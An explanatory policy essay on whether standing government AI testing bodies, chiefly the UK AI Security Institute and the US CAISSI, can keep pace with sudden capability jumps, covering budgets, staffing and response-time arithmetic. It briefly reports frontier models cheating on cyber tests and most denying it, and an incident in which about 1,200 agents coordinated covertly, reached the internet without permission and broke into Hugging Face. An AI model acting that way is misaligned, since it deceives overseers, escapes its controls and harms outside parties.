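# Permanent government expertise as protection against sudden jumps in AI capability

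## What are the government AI testing institutes, and what is a sudden capability jump?

Government AI testing institutes are public bodies whose technical staff test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and report to officials on what those models can do. Frontier models come from a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two main institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. Both date from 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

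### Seven names for two institutes

The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce (a foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses). By that autumn the government was calling it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November 2023, around the time Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety, it became the AI Safety Institute. In the foreword to the founding policy paper, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. Protecting against sudden jumps was therefore its stated purpose from the start, so it is fair to judge the institute by that standard. In February 2025 the government replaced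 "Safety" with "Security" in the name.

The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the change at the time as a continuation of the same core mission. A NIST staff bulletin (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within NIST.

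The American institute got its third name, CAISSI, because the White House preferred the word "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), that told all federal departments and agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST last edited its general topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the following day. The name CAISSI appears by 12 October in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), so the change came within two weeks of the order. Usage still varies, and some journalists were writing "CAISI" in December.

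### What the institutes do in an ordinary month

The institutes mostly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In a capability test, staff give the model a task, such as breaking into a mock company network, and the tools it would need. They run the test many times and compare the results with a threshold or with what human experts achieve. In a safeguard test, they try to persuade or trick the model into helping with something its developer trained it to refuse.

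The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after their release. These tests include whether a model can help with cyber attacks, how strong its safeguards are, and how autonomous it is, meaning its ability to carry out AI research, copy itself or escape human control. The institute also writes testing software, including Inspect, a toolkit anyone may use, and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example of its routine work, a set of cyber tests on five frontier models that the institute reported in July 2026. All five models cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. A model that passes by cheating has not demonstrated the skill being tested, so its score can mislead people who rely on it.

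The American list of duties overlaps with the British one but differs in emphasis. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. Autonomy is not on the list. The centre also assesses the capabilities and security flaws of foreign models and represents American interests abroad against regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

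Its recent work includes an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, and run the model themselves. Once those files are public, neither the developer nor any government can recall them. The developer of a closed model can respond to a bad test result by withdrawing access or tightening safeguards, but testing an open-weight model after its release can only help people learn what they now have to defend against.

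Neither institute licenses models. The British founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. The American position is less clear. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). The scheme is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CAISI takes part in the testing, but the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models the scheme covers, using a classified test of hacking ability (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based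 Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

In practice, the United States may already have something close to a licence for advanced models, without a statute behind it. In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a Senate bill requiring approval before any advanced model's release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Even if they are right, the White House and the security agencies make the decision, and CAISSI supplies evidence for it.

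### The usual pace, and what counts as a jump

A capability jump is an advance that arrives faster, or goes further, than the recent trend led governments to expect. Because the definition depends on expectations, a model can be a jump for a ministry but not for the engineers who built it. ChatGPT, for example, was a version of a model that OpenAI had finished training months earlier, and much of the shock in late 2022 came from officials and the public seeing for the first time what specialists had been watching for a while. Weak testing can also make an advance seem sudden. The British founding paper lists among its research problems an "evaluation-capability gap", in which testers underestimate what a system can do. When a better test later reveals more of the system's abilities, the model appears to have leapt ahead.

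Identifying a sudden jump requires a trend to compare it with. The most widely quoted trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes on half its attempts, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that time horizons on METR's tests double about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

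A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, and the number does not mean that it can work unattended for 27 hours. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two weaker results from the same update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The doubling time is therefore good evidence of progress in coding and similar work, but much weaker evidence of progress in work that requires judgment.

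Departures from the trend come in three kinds, and each gives a government a different problem.

**A steeper trend.** Progress stays smooth but speeds up, and no single model stands out. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and added that much larger training runs had brought no "very large jumps". Some of the steepening depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision of the test suite, gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days under the older suite. Still, a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is shorter than any of these, and successive estimates have mostly fallen. A department that drew up its plans in 2024 would by now be well behind, even though there was no single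 week in which it was obviously surprised.

In a **one-off step**, a new model lands far above the trend line. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes what this is like for a METR staff member, who had better data than almost any official has. When the staff member made a set of forecasts early in 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend from 2019 to 2025 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, similarly surprised governments with its hacking skill. Governments can't tell from a single high result whether it is a one-off step or the start of a steeper trend. They have to see the next few models to find out, and waiting for those uses up some of their time to respond.

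**Outsiders may learn of an advance late.** A developer can train a model and use it in-house for months before releasing it, or never release it. Such a model can also speed up the company's own research. In autumn 2026, METR staff went inside Anthropic to measure this effect, and on 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report as finding that capabilities had been advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

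The comparison period ends in October 2025, so the faster progress may have been under way for up to a year before outsiders saw a measurement of it. Mowshowitz notes that the finding fits what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying, and some of the gain was visible in released models, but outsiders could not put a number on it without access. Even after publication, they could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it could help rival developers. Much of the institutes' work is testing models shortly before release, which would detect such an advance only at the end of a model's time in-house.

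### The incremental-progress assumption

Governments have mostly chosen to regulate AI in stages. The British founding paper describes an "iterative regulatory framework" in which officials set light rules, watch what happens, and adjust. There is a good case for this approach, because nobody knows in detail what the next models will do. A detailed statute written in 2023 would have dealt with chatbots but hardly with software agents that work alone for hours. However, the approach works only if each step in the technology is small enough for officials to observe and respond to before the next one arrives. Its defenders seldom state this incremental-progress assumption.

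Part of the effect of a slow response can be calculated. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every *D* days, and a government takes *L* days to act on a change after noticing it, the models it ends up regulating can complete tasks 2 to the power *L/D* times as long as the ones it noticed could. The table shows this factor for three delays. The longest comes from the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the US House of Representatives. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, according to Hashim and colleagues.

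| Delay between noticing and acting | Growth in task length, doubling every 210 days | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days (longest review under the June 2026 US order) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year (an annual review of the rules) | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months (most of the SAFE AI Act) | 6 times | 32 times |

These figures assume a smooth curve, and a sudden jump would come on top of them. They also measure task length, which is only a rough guide to danger. A model can go from 10-hour tasks to 20-hour tasks without getting better at designing a pathogen, or cross a threshold in hacking with a much smaller gain. Even so, the table suggests that a 30-day test is short enough to keep up with the present pace and that ordinary lawmaking is too slow. A government has to act within the response window, the time between the first sign of a new capability and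 the point at which a response would come too late. Nobody can tell the length of that window from a chart in advance, because it depends on what the capability is and who else can get hold of it.

Capability jumps can also be hard to observe. A test can show officials how far a model has advanced only while some of its tasks are still too hard for the model. METR acknowledged in January 2026 that even its revised suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By November it had added longer tasks, but the full title of its update still warned that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

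Those who think the assumption will hold can point to Greenblatt's observation that even very large increases in training had produced no great leap by mid-2025, and to the weak results on judgment, which suggest that some abilities will lag behind coding. Both are good reasons to doubt that a leap will come from nowhere, but they are weaker evidence against progress that keeps accelerating or that a company has not yet disclosed. The SAFE AI Act would instead let the American centre require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, so that each step is small enough for officials to follow.

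## Why might a permanent expert team protect against a jump?

A government that waits for a jump in AI capability before hiring people who can assess it may not have them in place until it is too late to act. This is the basic case for standing capacity, meaning the staff, tools, computing power and access arrangements that a government keeps in place before it needs them. The case depends on four premises, each of which faces a serious objection: jumps are possible and their timing is hard to predict, building expertise takes longer than a jump would allow, early knowledge improves the response, and standing capacity costs little compared with the possible loss.

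Two American think tanks make the case in terms of "readiness". After the releases of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that the federal government was "largely unprepared" for models that could carry out large cyber attacks on their own, despite more than a year of warning. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, worries more about losing a race with China, but its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls for a larger centre with better-paid staff.

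Wasil, Smith and colleagues made an earlier academic version of the argument in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. They proposed regular drills and a standing unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. In September 2024 an international group of experts, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, also called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

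### Jumps are possible and hard to date

AISI has better data on AI hacking than almost any other public body, but it has had trouble keeping its trend line up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it is unclear whether the two models mark a new, faster trend.

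Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues against expecting sudden jumps in AI capability, because discontinuities are rare across technologies and the general capabilities of AI models have tended not to show large ones. The paper finds one counterargument most compelling, that a model might gain several new abilities at once when its reasoning passes some threshold of coherence. It responds that other technologies also have thresholds and still seldom jump.

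The same paper acknowledges that earlier studies found significant jumps on particular tasks, and a jump on one task can cause a crisis for a government. The models of April 2026 caused alarm because of hacking, regardless of how much their general ability had changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expects self-sustaining acceleration in narrow capabilities sooner than in broad ones, and warns that sudden gains leave less time to put safeguards in place.

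AI progress can also be continuous but too fast for a government to keep up with. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe how this could happen in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose co-authors include academics and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. As AI systems take over AI research, the effective research workforce grows and builds better systems, but new ideas also get harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure the balance between these two effects. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if *r* is below 1 and speeds up for as long as *r* stays above 1.

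Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. But other bottlenecks may well appear. Training runs can take three months or more, experiments need computing power, and the evidence is mixed on whether that power would run short. Chan and colleagues also judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start the process. The scenario's timing is therefore unknown, but the evidence doesn't justify ruling it out.

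The readiness advocates put much less weight on surprise. The America First Policy Institute argues that the government could have foreseen the rise of deep learning and its demand for electricity, because "straight lines on graphs could have told us the future". If dangerous capabilities were that predictable, a government would mainly need a few good forecasters and could hire testers on a schedule. AISI's experience with its cyber trend suggests that forecasters are not enough, since two models well exceeded the trend even though AISI was updating it every few months.

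### Expertise takes longer to build than a jump leaves

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments keep investing in research and talent whatever they believe about timelines, because such investments take years to produce results. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to check a similar claim. They listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as verifying what a model can do or containing it, and rated 13 of them on whether a competent government could improvise them in the time available. For 12 of the 13, they judged that it mostly could not. This evidence is weak, since the researchers did the rating themselves and left most of the list unrated.

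Britain's record is more useful because Britain built such a team from almost nothing. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) dates the announcement of the Foundation Model Taskforce to 24 April 2023. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute that grew out of the taskforce published its first test results on 20 May 2024. It therefore took just under 13 months to get from the announcement to published results. Progress reports by the taskforce's chair, the technology entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, describe the steps in between.

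| Date | Weeks since announcement | State of the team |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | 0 | £100 million committed |
| June 2023 | about 8 | Hogarth arrives and finds one frontier AI researcher in the department |
| 7 September 2023 | 19 | Researchers with over 50 years of combined frontier experience |
| 30 October 2023 | 27 | Research team tripled, with 150 years of combined experience |
| 5 February 2024 | 41 | 23 technical researchers; testing of unreleased models has begun |
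| 20 May 2024 | 56 | Over 30 technical researchers; first published results |

The 41 weeks matter more to a minister than the 56, because officials can act on results that the public has not seen. Some of the delay was also not spent building the capacity to test models, since the taskforce's original job, according to Akin Gump, was to develop British models, and testing became its main work only later. About 33 weeks passed between Hogarth's arrival and the announcement in *third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) that pre-deployment testing had begun. Still, the first published results, which came after 56 weeks, covered five models that the public was already using.

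The same history is also the best evidence that a government can hire quickly when it wants to. The Frontier AI Taskforce's *first progress report* (2023) describes how its staff grew in 11 weeks from one researcher with three years of frontier experience to a team with more than 50 years combined. A government that could repeat that in an emergency might reasonably decide not to pay for a team in quiet years.

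A government trying to build a team as quickly as Hogarth did would also need similar conditions. Ministers had committed the money before he arrived, and during his first 11 weeks he had the prime minister's backing, promises of model access from the leading companies and a world summit approaching. In a real emergency, companies and other governments would be trying to hire the same few people. Recruits also need testing tools, and about five months passed between the 11-week report and the announcement that testing had begun. A team starting today could save some of that time by using Inspect, AISI's free testing software, but it would have to build harder tests, because models now attempt attacks that would take a human expert 20 hours.

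### A time budget

These delays matter only in relation to the response window. Standing capacity works as a hedge when:

access delay + testing + interpretation + decision < response window

Access delay is the time a body needs to get hold of the model. Interpretation means working out what the scores imply outside the laboratory, and decision is the time ministers or officials take to choose a response. The figures below are illustrative, but two weeks for testing is plausible, since AISI and CAISI published preliminary results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 a week after its release.

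| Step | Prepared body (weeks) | Body that must first hire (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and setting up | 0 | 26 |
| Access delay | 1 | 1 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretation | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **6** | **32** |

The one good public estimate for the other side of the comparison comes from AISI and concerns hacking. Developers can restrict access to a dangerous skill only until an open-weight model acquires it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how long that takes. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for older closed models with similar scores. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released just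 under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as a "preparation time" for people who defend computer systems.

Four to seven months is 17 to 30 weeks. The prepared body finishes in six weeks, leaving 11 to 24 weeks to spare. Defenders need that time because hospitals and banks must still patch their software after they are warned. The body that must first hire takes 32 weeks, so it finishes 2 to 15 weeks too late. Its findings would also be out of date. If task lengths double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks and about 4 in 32 weeks. Britain's fastest hiring would only partly solve the unprepared body's problem, because 11 weeks of recruitment plus the six-week process takes 17 weeks, the whole of the shorter window.

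The length of this window is uncertain. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, and the institute made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate also comes from fairly ordinary progress, and AISI cautions that it does not predict whether open models will match the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a jump is harder to copy than a normal improvement, the window after it will be longer.

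CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. In The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing company Irregular, found a similar pattern on the company's own long attack scenarios. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

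The length of the window therefore depends on how often an open model must succeed to be dangerous. An attacker who can run a model repeatedly may need only one success in ten, and by that standard the window closes well before open models catch up on average.

Even the shortest of these windows assumes that a company has released the model and outsiders can see what it does. With an internal model, a government may have only days. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly working in isolation on hacking tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Officials could probably have learned of it only from one of the two companies. If the first sign of such an event left five days to respond, the prepared body, which needs 14 days for testing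 alone, would be nine days late even if access, interpretation and decision took no time.

The six-week process also fails in the fast scenario that Chan and colleagues consider, where a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. By the time ministers decided, the model they were considering would be more than a year's progress behind the newest one.

More staff would not solve this. The body would have to do some of the steps before the jump. Wasil and colleagues proposed placing auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors the American nuclear regulator keeps at power plants. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent bodies could test systems before a company starts using them internally. Both measures would shorten the access delay and let testers start earlier. Governments can also decide faster by agreeing in advance which test results will trigger which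 measures.

### Early knowledge improves the response

IFP's best evidence for this is the government's response to Mythos, which officials learned about late. In the days after its release, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency still had no access to the model.

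A sceptic could cite the same episode against a permanent team. The United States already had a standing centre and, by IFP's own account, over a year of warning. If officials knew that dangerous hacking ability was coming and did not prepare, more knowledge might not have helped. IFP answers that officials seldom got knowledge they could use. Briefings were rare and general, and nobody had the resources to answer questions such as whether AI systems already running on sensitive government networks had exploitable flaws. This is plausible, since a bank that hears only that models are getting better at hacking does not know which systems to fix or how long it has. But a precise finding still has to reach someone with the authority and the will to act on it, and a testing body cannot guarantee that.

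A few weeks' notice also helps more with some dangers than others. In hacking, attack and defence are both largely digital, so AI can speed up both, and defenders could do a lot with 11 extra weeks. Chan and colleagues point out that biology is different, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. A test result helps there only if it comes much earlier than that, or if the government has already prepared countermeasures.

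A team can also spend years preparing for the wrong thing. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate the symptomless spread that defined COVID-19. Testers likewise write tests for dangers they have already thought of. The usual reply is that people adapt more easily than plans do, and the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues offers some tentative support. The abilities to mobilise institutions and act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried, so these general skills seem worth having whichever crisis comes. They also cite Chatham House research that found governments built their response networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, not beforehand. A permanent team would at least have contacts in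 place before a crisis began.

### The cost is small beside the possible loss

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. The America First Policy Institute suggests $50 million to $100 million. These sums are tiny by the standards of national defence, but that alone does not justify them, because almost any precaution looks cheap beside a catastrophe. A government also has to ask how likely the loss is and how much of it the team would prevent. A simple break-even rule puts these together:

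probability × share of loss avoided × loss > cost

Suppose a team costs £66 million a year, about what Britain spends on AISI. Suppose also that each year brings a 5% chance of a jump that does serious harm, and that the team's work would avoid 1% of that harm. The expected saving is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, of the loss. For the team to pay for itself, the loss must exceed £66 million divided by 0.0005, which is £132 billion, a little over 4% of Britain's annual output. The answer is very sensitive to the guesses:

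| Yearly chance of a harmful jump | Team avoids 0.1% of loss | Team avoids 1% | Team avoids 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £6.6 trillion | £660 billion | £66 billion |
| 5% | £1.32 trillion | £132 billion | £13.2 billion |

The losses in this table differ by a factor of 500, and nobody can say with much confidence which cell is right. Mengesha and colleagues note that experts disagree about AI timelines by orders of magnitude. They recommend that governments choose measures that help in many possible futures and add cheap protection against the worst ones. A standing team does well by that test, since its cost is known and modest. But the method ranks measures only roughly, so a government could use it to decide that a team is worth having and still not know whether to spend £20 million or £200 million.

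The share of loss avoided also depends on how much time a jump leaves for a response. If half of all harmful jumps leave less than six weeks, the team prevents nothing in those cases and must avoid 2% of the loss in the others to average 1%. The share depends on the rest of the government too. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues examined, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so a single gap could make the response fail. An excellent laboratory in a country with no legal power to shut down a model might avoid almost none of the loss. The rule should then count the cost of filling these gaps as well as the cost of the response.

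The rule also leaves out harm the team might do. A false alarm could hold back a useful model, and a poor test that finds no danger could reassure people who ought to worry. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to constrain AI research by slowing every company except a favoured one. The rule also omits the value of the team's work in a year without a jump, such as finding security flaws in foreign models or advising departments on which systems to buy.

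The rule also doesn't settle whose losses count. A British team that gives the first warning of a dangerous model may prevent larger losses abroad than at home, so a Treasury that counts only British losses will spend less than would be best for the world. The calculation also compares a permanent team with doing nothing. If private evaluators, reserve experts or allied governments could do part of the work, the calculation should count only the benefit the team adds.

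## How large and how secure are the institutes?

Britain spends six to eight times as much on its testing institute as the United States does, and employs more than three times as many people. British ministers set the institute's budget several years ahead, while the American centre depends on a yearly decision by Congress. The American centre has also had no permanent director since July 2026. Neither body has a law of its own, so the government of the day can rename or redirect it without passing legislation.

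### Britain's £66 million and what comes after it

The AI Security Institute puts its budget at £66 million per financial year, but that figure matches only the year that ended in March 2026. In October 2025 its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), published research budgets that gave the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. The ministry said the aim was to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what about £55 million bought in 2025/26, a real cut of about a sixth.

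A year later ministers changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing new systems, research and technical standards. The announcement doesn't say which years the money covers, and the yearly budget depends on that. If it covers the four years of the existing plan, the institute will have an average of £90 million a year. If it covers only the three years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year over that period. Either would be a large increase, though it would still fund a bigger version of the same institute.

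The same Budget set up other bodies to do some of the work that follows a warning. According to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), ministers gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that looks for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI will have to pass its findings to these new bodies, which will still be hiring if a jump comes in the next year or so.

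The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, up from just over 30 in May 2024, plus policy and operations teams. It can also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers at universities and other laboratories.

### America's $10 million or $15 million

The American centre's budget for fiscal 2026, the year that ended on 30 September 2026, is given as either $10 million or $15 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress gave the centre $10 million for that year and for each of the two before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's figure of $15 million includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology. The centre could spread the loan over fiscal 2025 and 2026.

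ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November, gives the lower figure. The two-year loan had ended by then. Unless the Commerce Department has found other money, the centre began the current fiscal year with a third less than the year before.

The same two figures explain why comparisons with Britain disagree. The Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, while Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, put British funding at almost six times the American level. In October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the $10 million appropriation, and £66 million is about $89 million, just under six times $15 million.

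The centre's headcount is less certain. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff. According to IFP, comparable bodies have 6 to 10 technical staff for each support employee. If AISI's ratio is similar, its 100 technical staff imply a total of 110 to 117, so the centre would have fewer than 40.

An estimate based on the budget gives a similar number. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, then adds 10% for other overheads and a further 18% for contractors, grants and computing power. On those assumptions, $10 million pays for about 22 people and $15 million for about 33. A reasonable estimate for the American centre is therefore 20 to 40 staff. AISI may have gained more technical staff than that in two years.

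The centre can draw on experts it does not employ. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) described a taskforce, chaired by the centre, that brings in specialists from the Departments of Energy, War and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. This helps most with biology and nuclear weapons, where the government already employs experts, and less with running and interpreting tests on a new model, because few people anywhere in government can do that.

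### Beside the companies' spending

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing power in 2024. That was about 80 times AISI's budget for 2025/26 and about 700 times the American appropriation. Developers' spending has grown a great deal since.

These ratios are a better guide to bargaining power than to whether an institute can do its job. A company can outbid a government for any individual researcher, and it can release models faster than a government can add testers. But testing a finished model costs far less than training it, so an institute can test models without a company's budget, just as a car safety agency can run crash tests without a carmaker's.

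Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models AISI tests. The credits could be worth more than three times AISI's planned budget for 2026/27.

A better benchmark is the cost of the work a government has asked for. IFP estimated that the centre's full list of duties would cost $84 million, and that a reduced version, with basic tests and little contact with industry or allies, would cost $26 million a year. An appropriation of $10 million covers 12% of the full version and 38% of the reduced one.

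IFP wants a larger centre, and it checked its staffing estimates partly against AISI's, so its total is not independent of the British comparison. Its assumption that tests will run for many years before they need major updates probably makes the total too low. AISI and METR have both had to revise their trend estimates or test suites within months because models surpassed them.

### How permanent are they?

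A standing body must still have its staff, money and purpose when a jump happens. The British institute does fairly well on money. CaSE, which campaigns for British science, welcomed the ministry's plan in its *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) as the first multi-year budget since 2022, because it lets research bodies plan ahead. However, the ministry calls its figures a guide and reserves the right to move money away from work that does not deliver. According to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the government will also hold a new spending review in 2027, and ministers could then revise the later years.

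In law the institute is part of its ministry. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes it as a directorate, an ordinary civil service unit. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a coming bill would turn it into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers, and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Parliament has not passed such a bill. The institute has so far depended on continuity of people and political goodwill. Ian Hogarth is still its chair, and it has kept growing under governments of both main parties. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in September 2025.

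The American centre's appropriation has stayed the same for three years while its purpose has changed. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed five areas of focus: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The centre still tests for dangerous capabilities, but a team whose leaders judge it by the adoption of American AI has less reason to spend limited time looking for unexpected dangers in American models.

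A few other governments run similar bodies, on different legal footings.

| Body | Size | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £60m planned for 2026/27, before the October 2026 increase; over 100 technical staff | Directorate of a ministry, no statute |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10m appropriation; an estimated 20 to 40 staff | Centre within NIST, no statute |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025 | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act |
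| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50m over five years from 2024 | Part of the industry ministry's work, no statute |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50m for its host research centre, announced in 2022 | Centre at Nanyang Technological University |

The EU's office has the strongest legal position, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Its headcount isn't comparable with AISI's because many of its staff write guidance and enforce rules. Canada's and Singapore's funding is closer in size to the American appropriation than to the British budget, and Singapore's also pays for research on subjects such as privacy.

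### Three directors in four months

The American centre's leadership was unstable in 2026. Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, became director in April. The White House removed Burns four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that Fall had served three months and that nobody had given a reason for the resignation. The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

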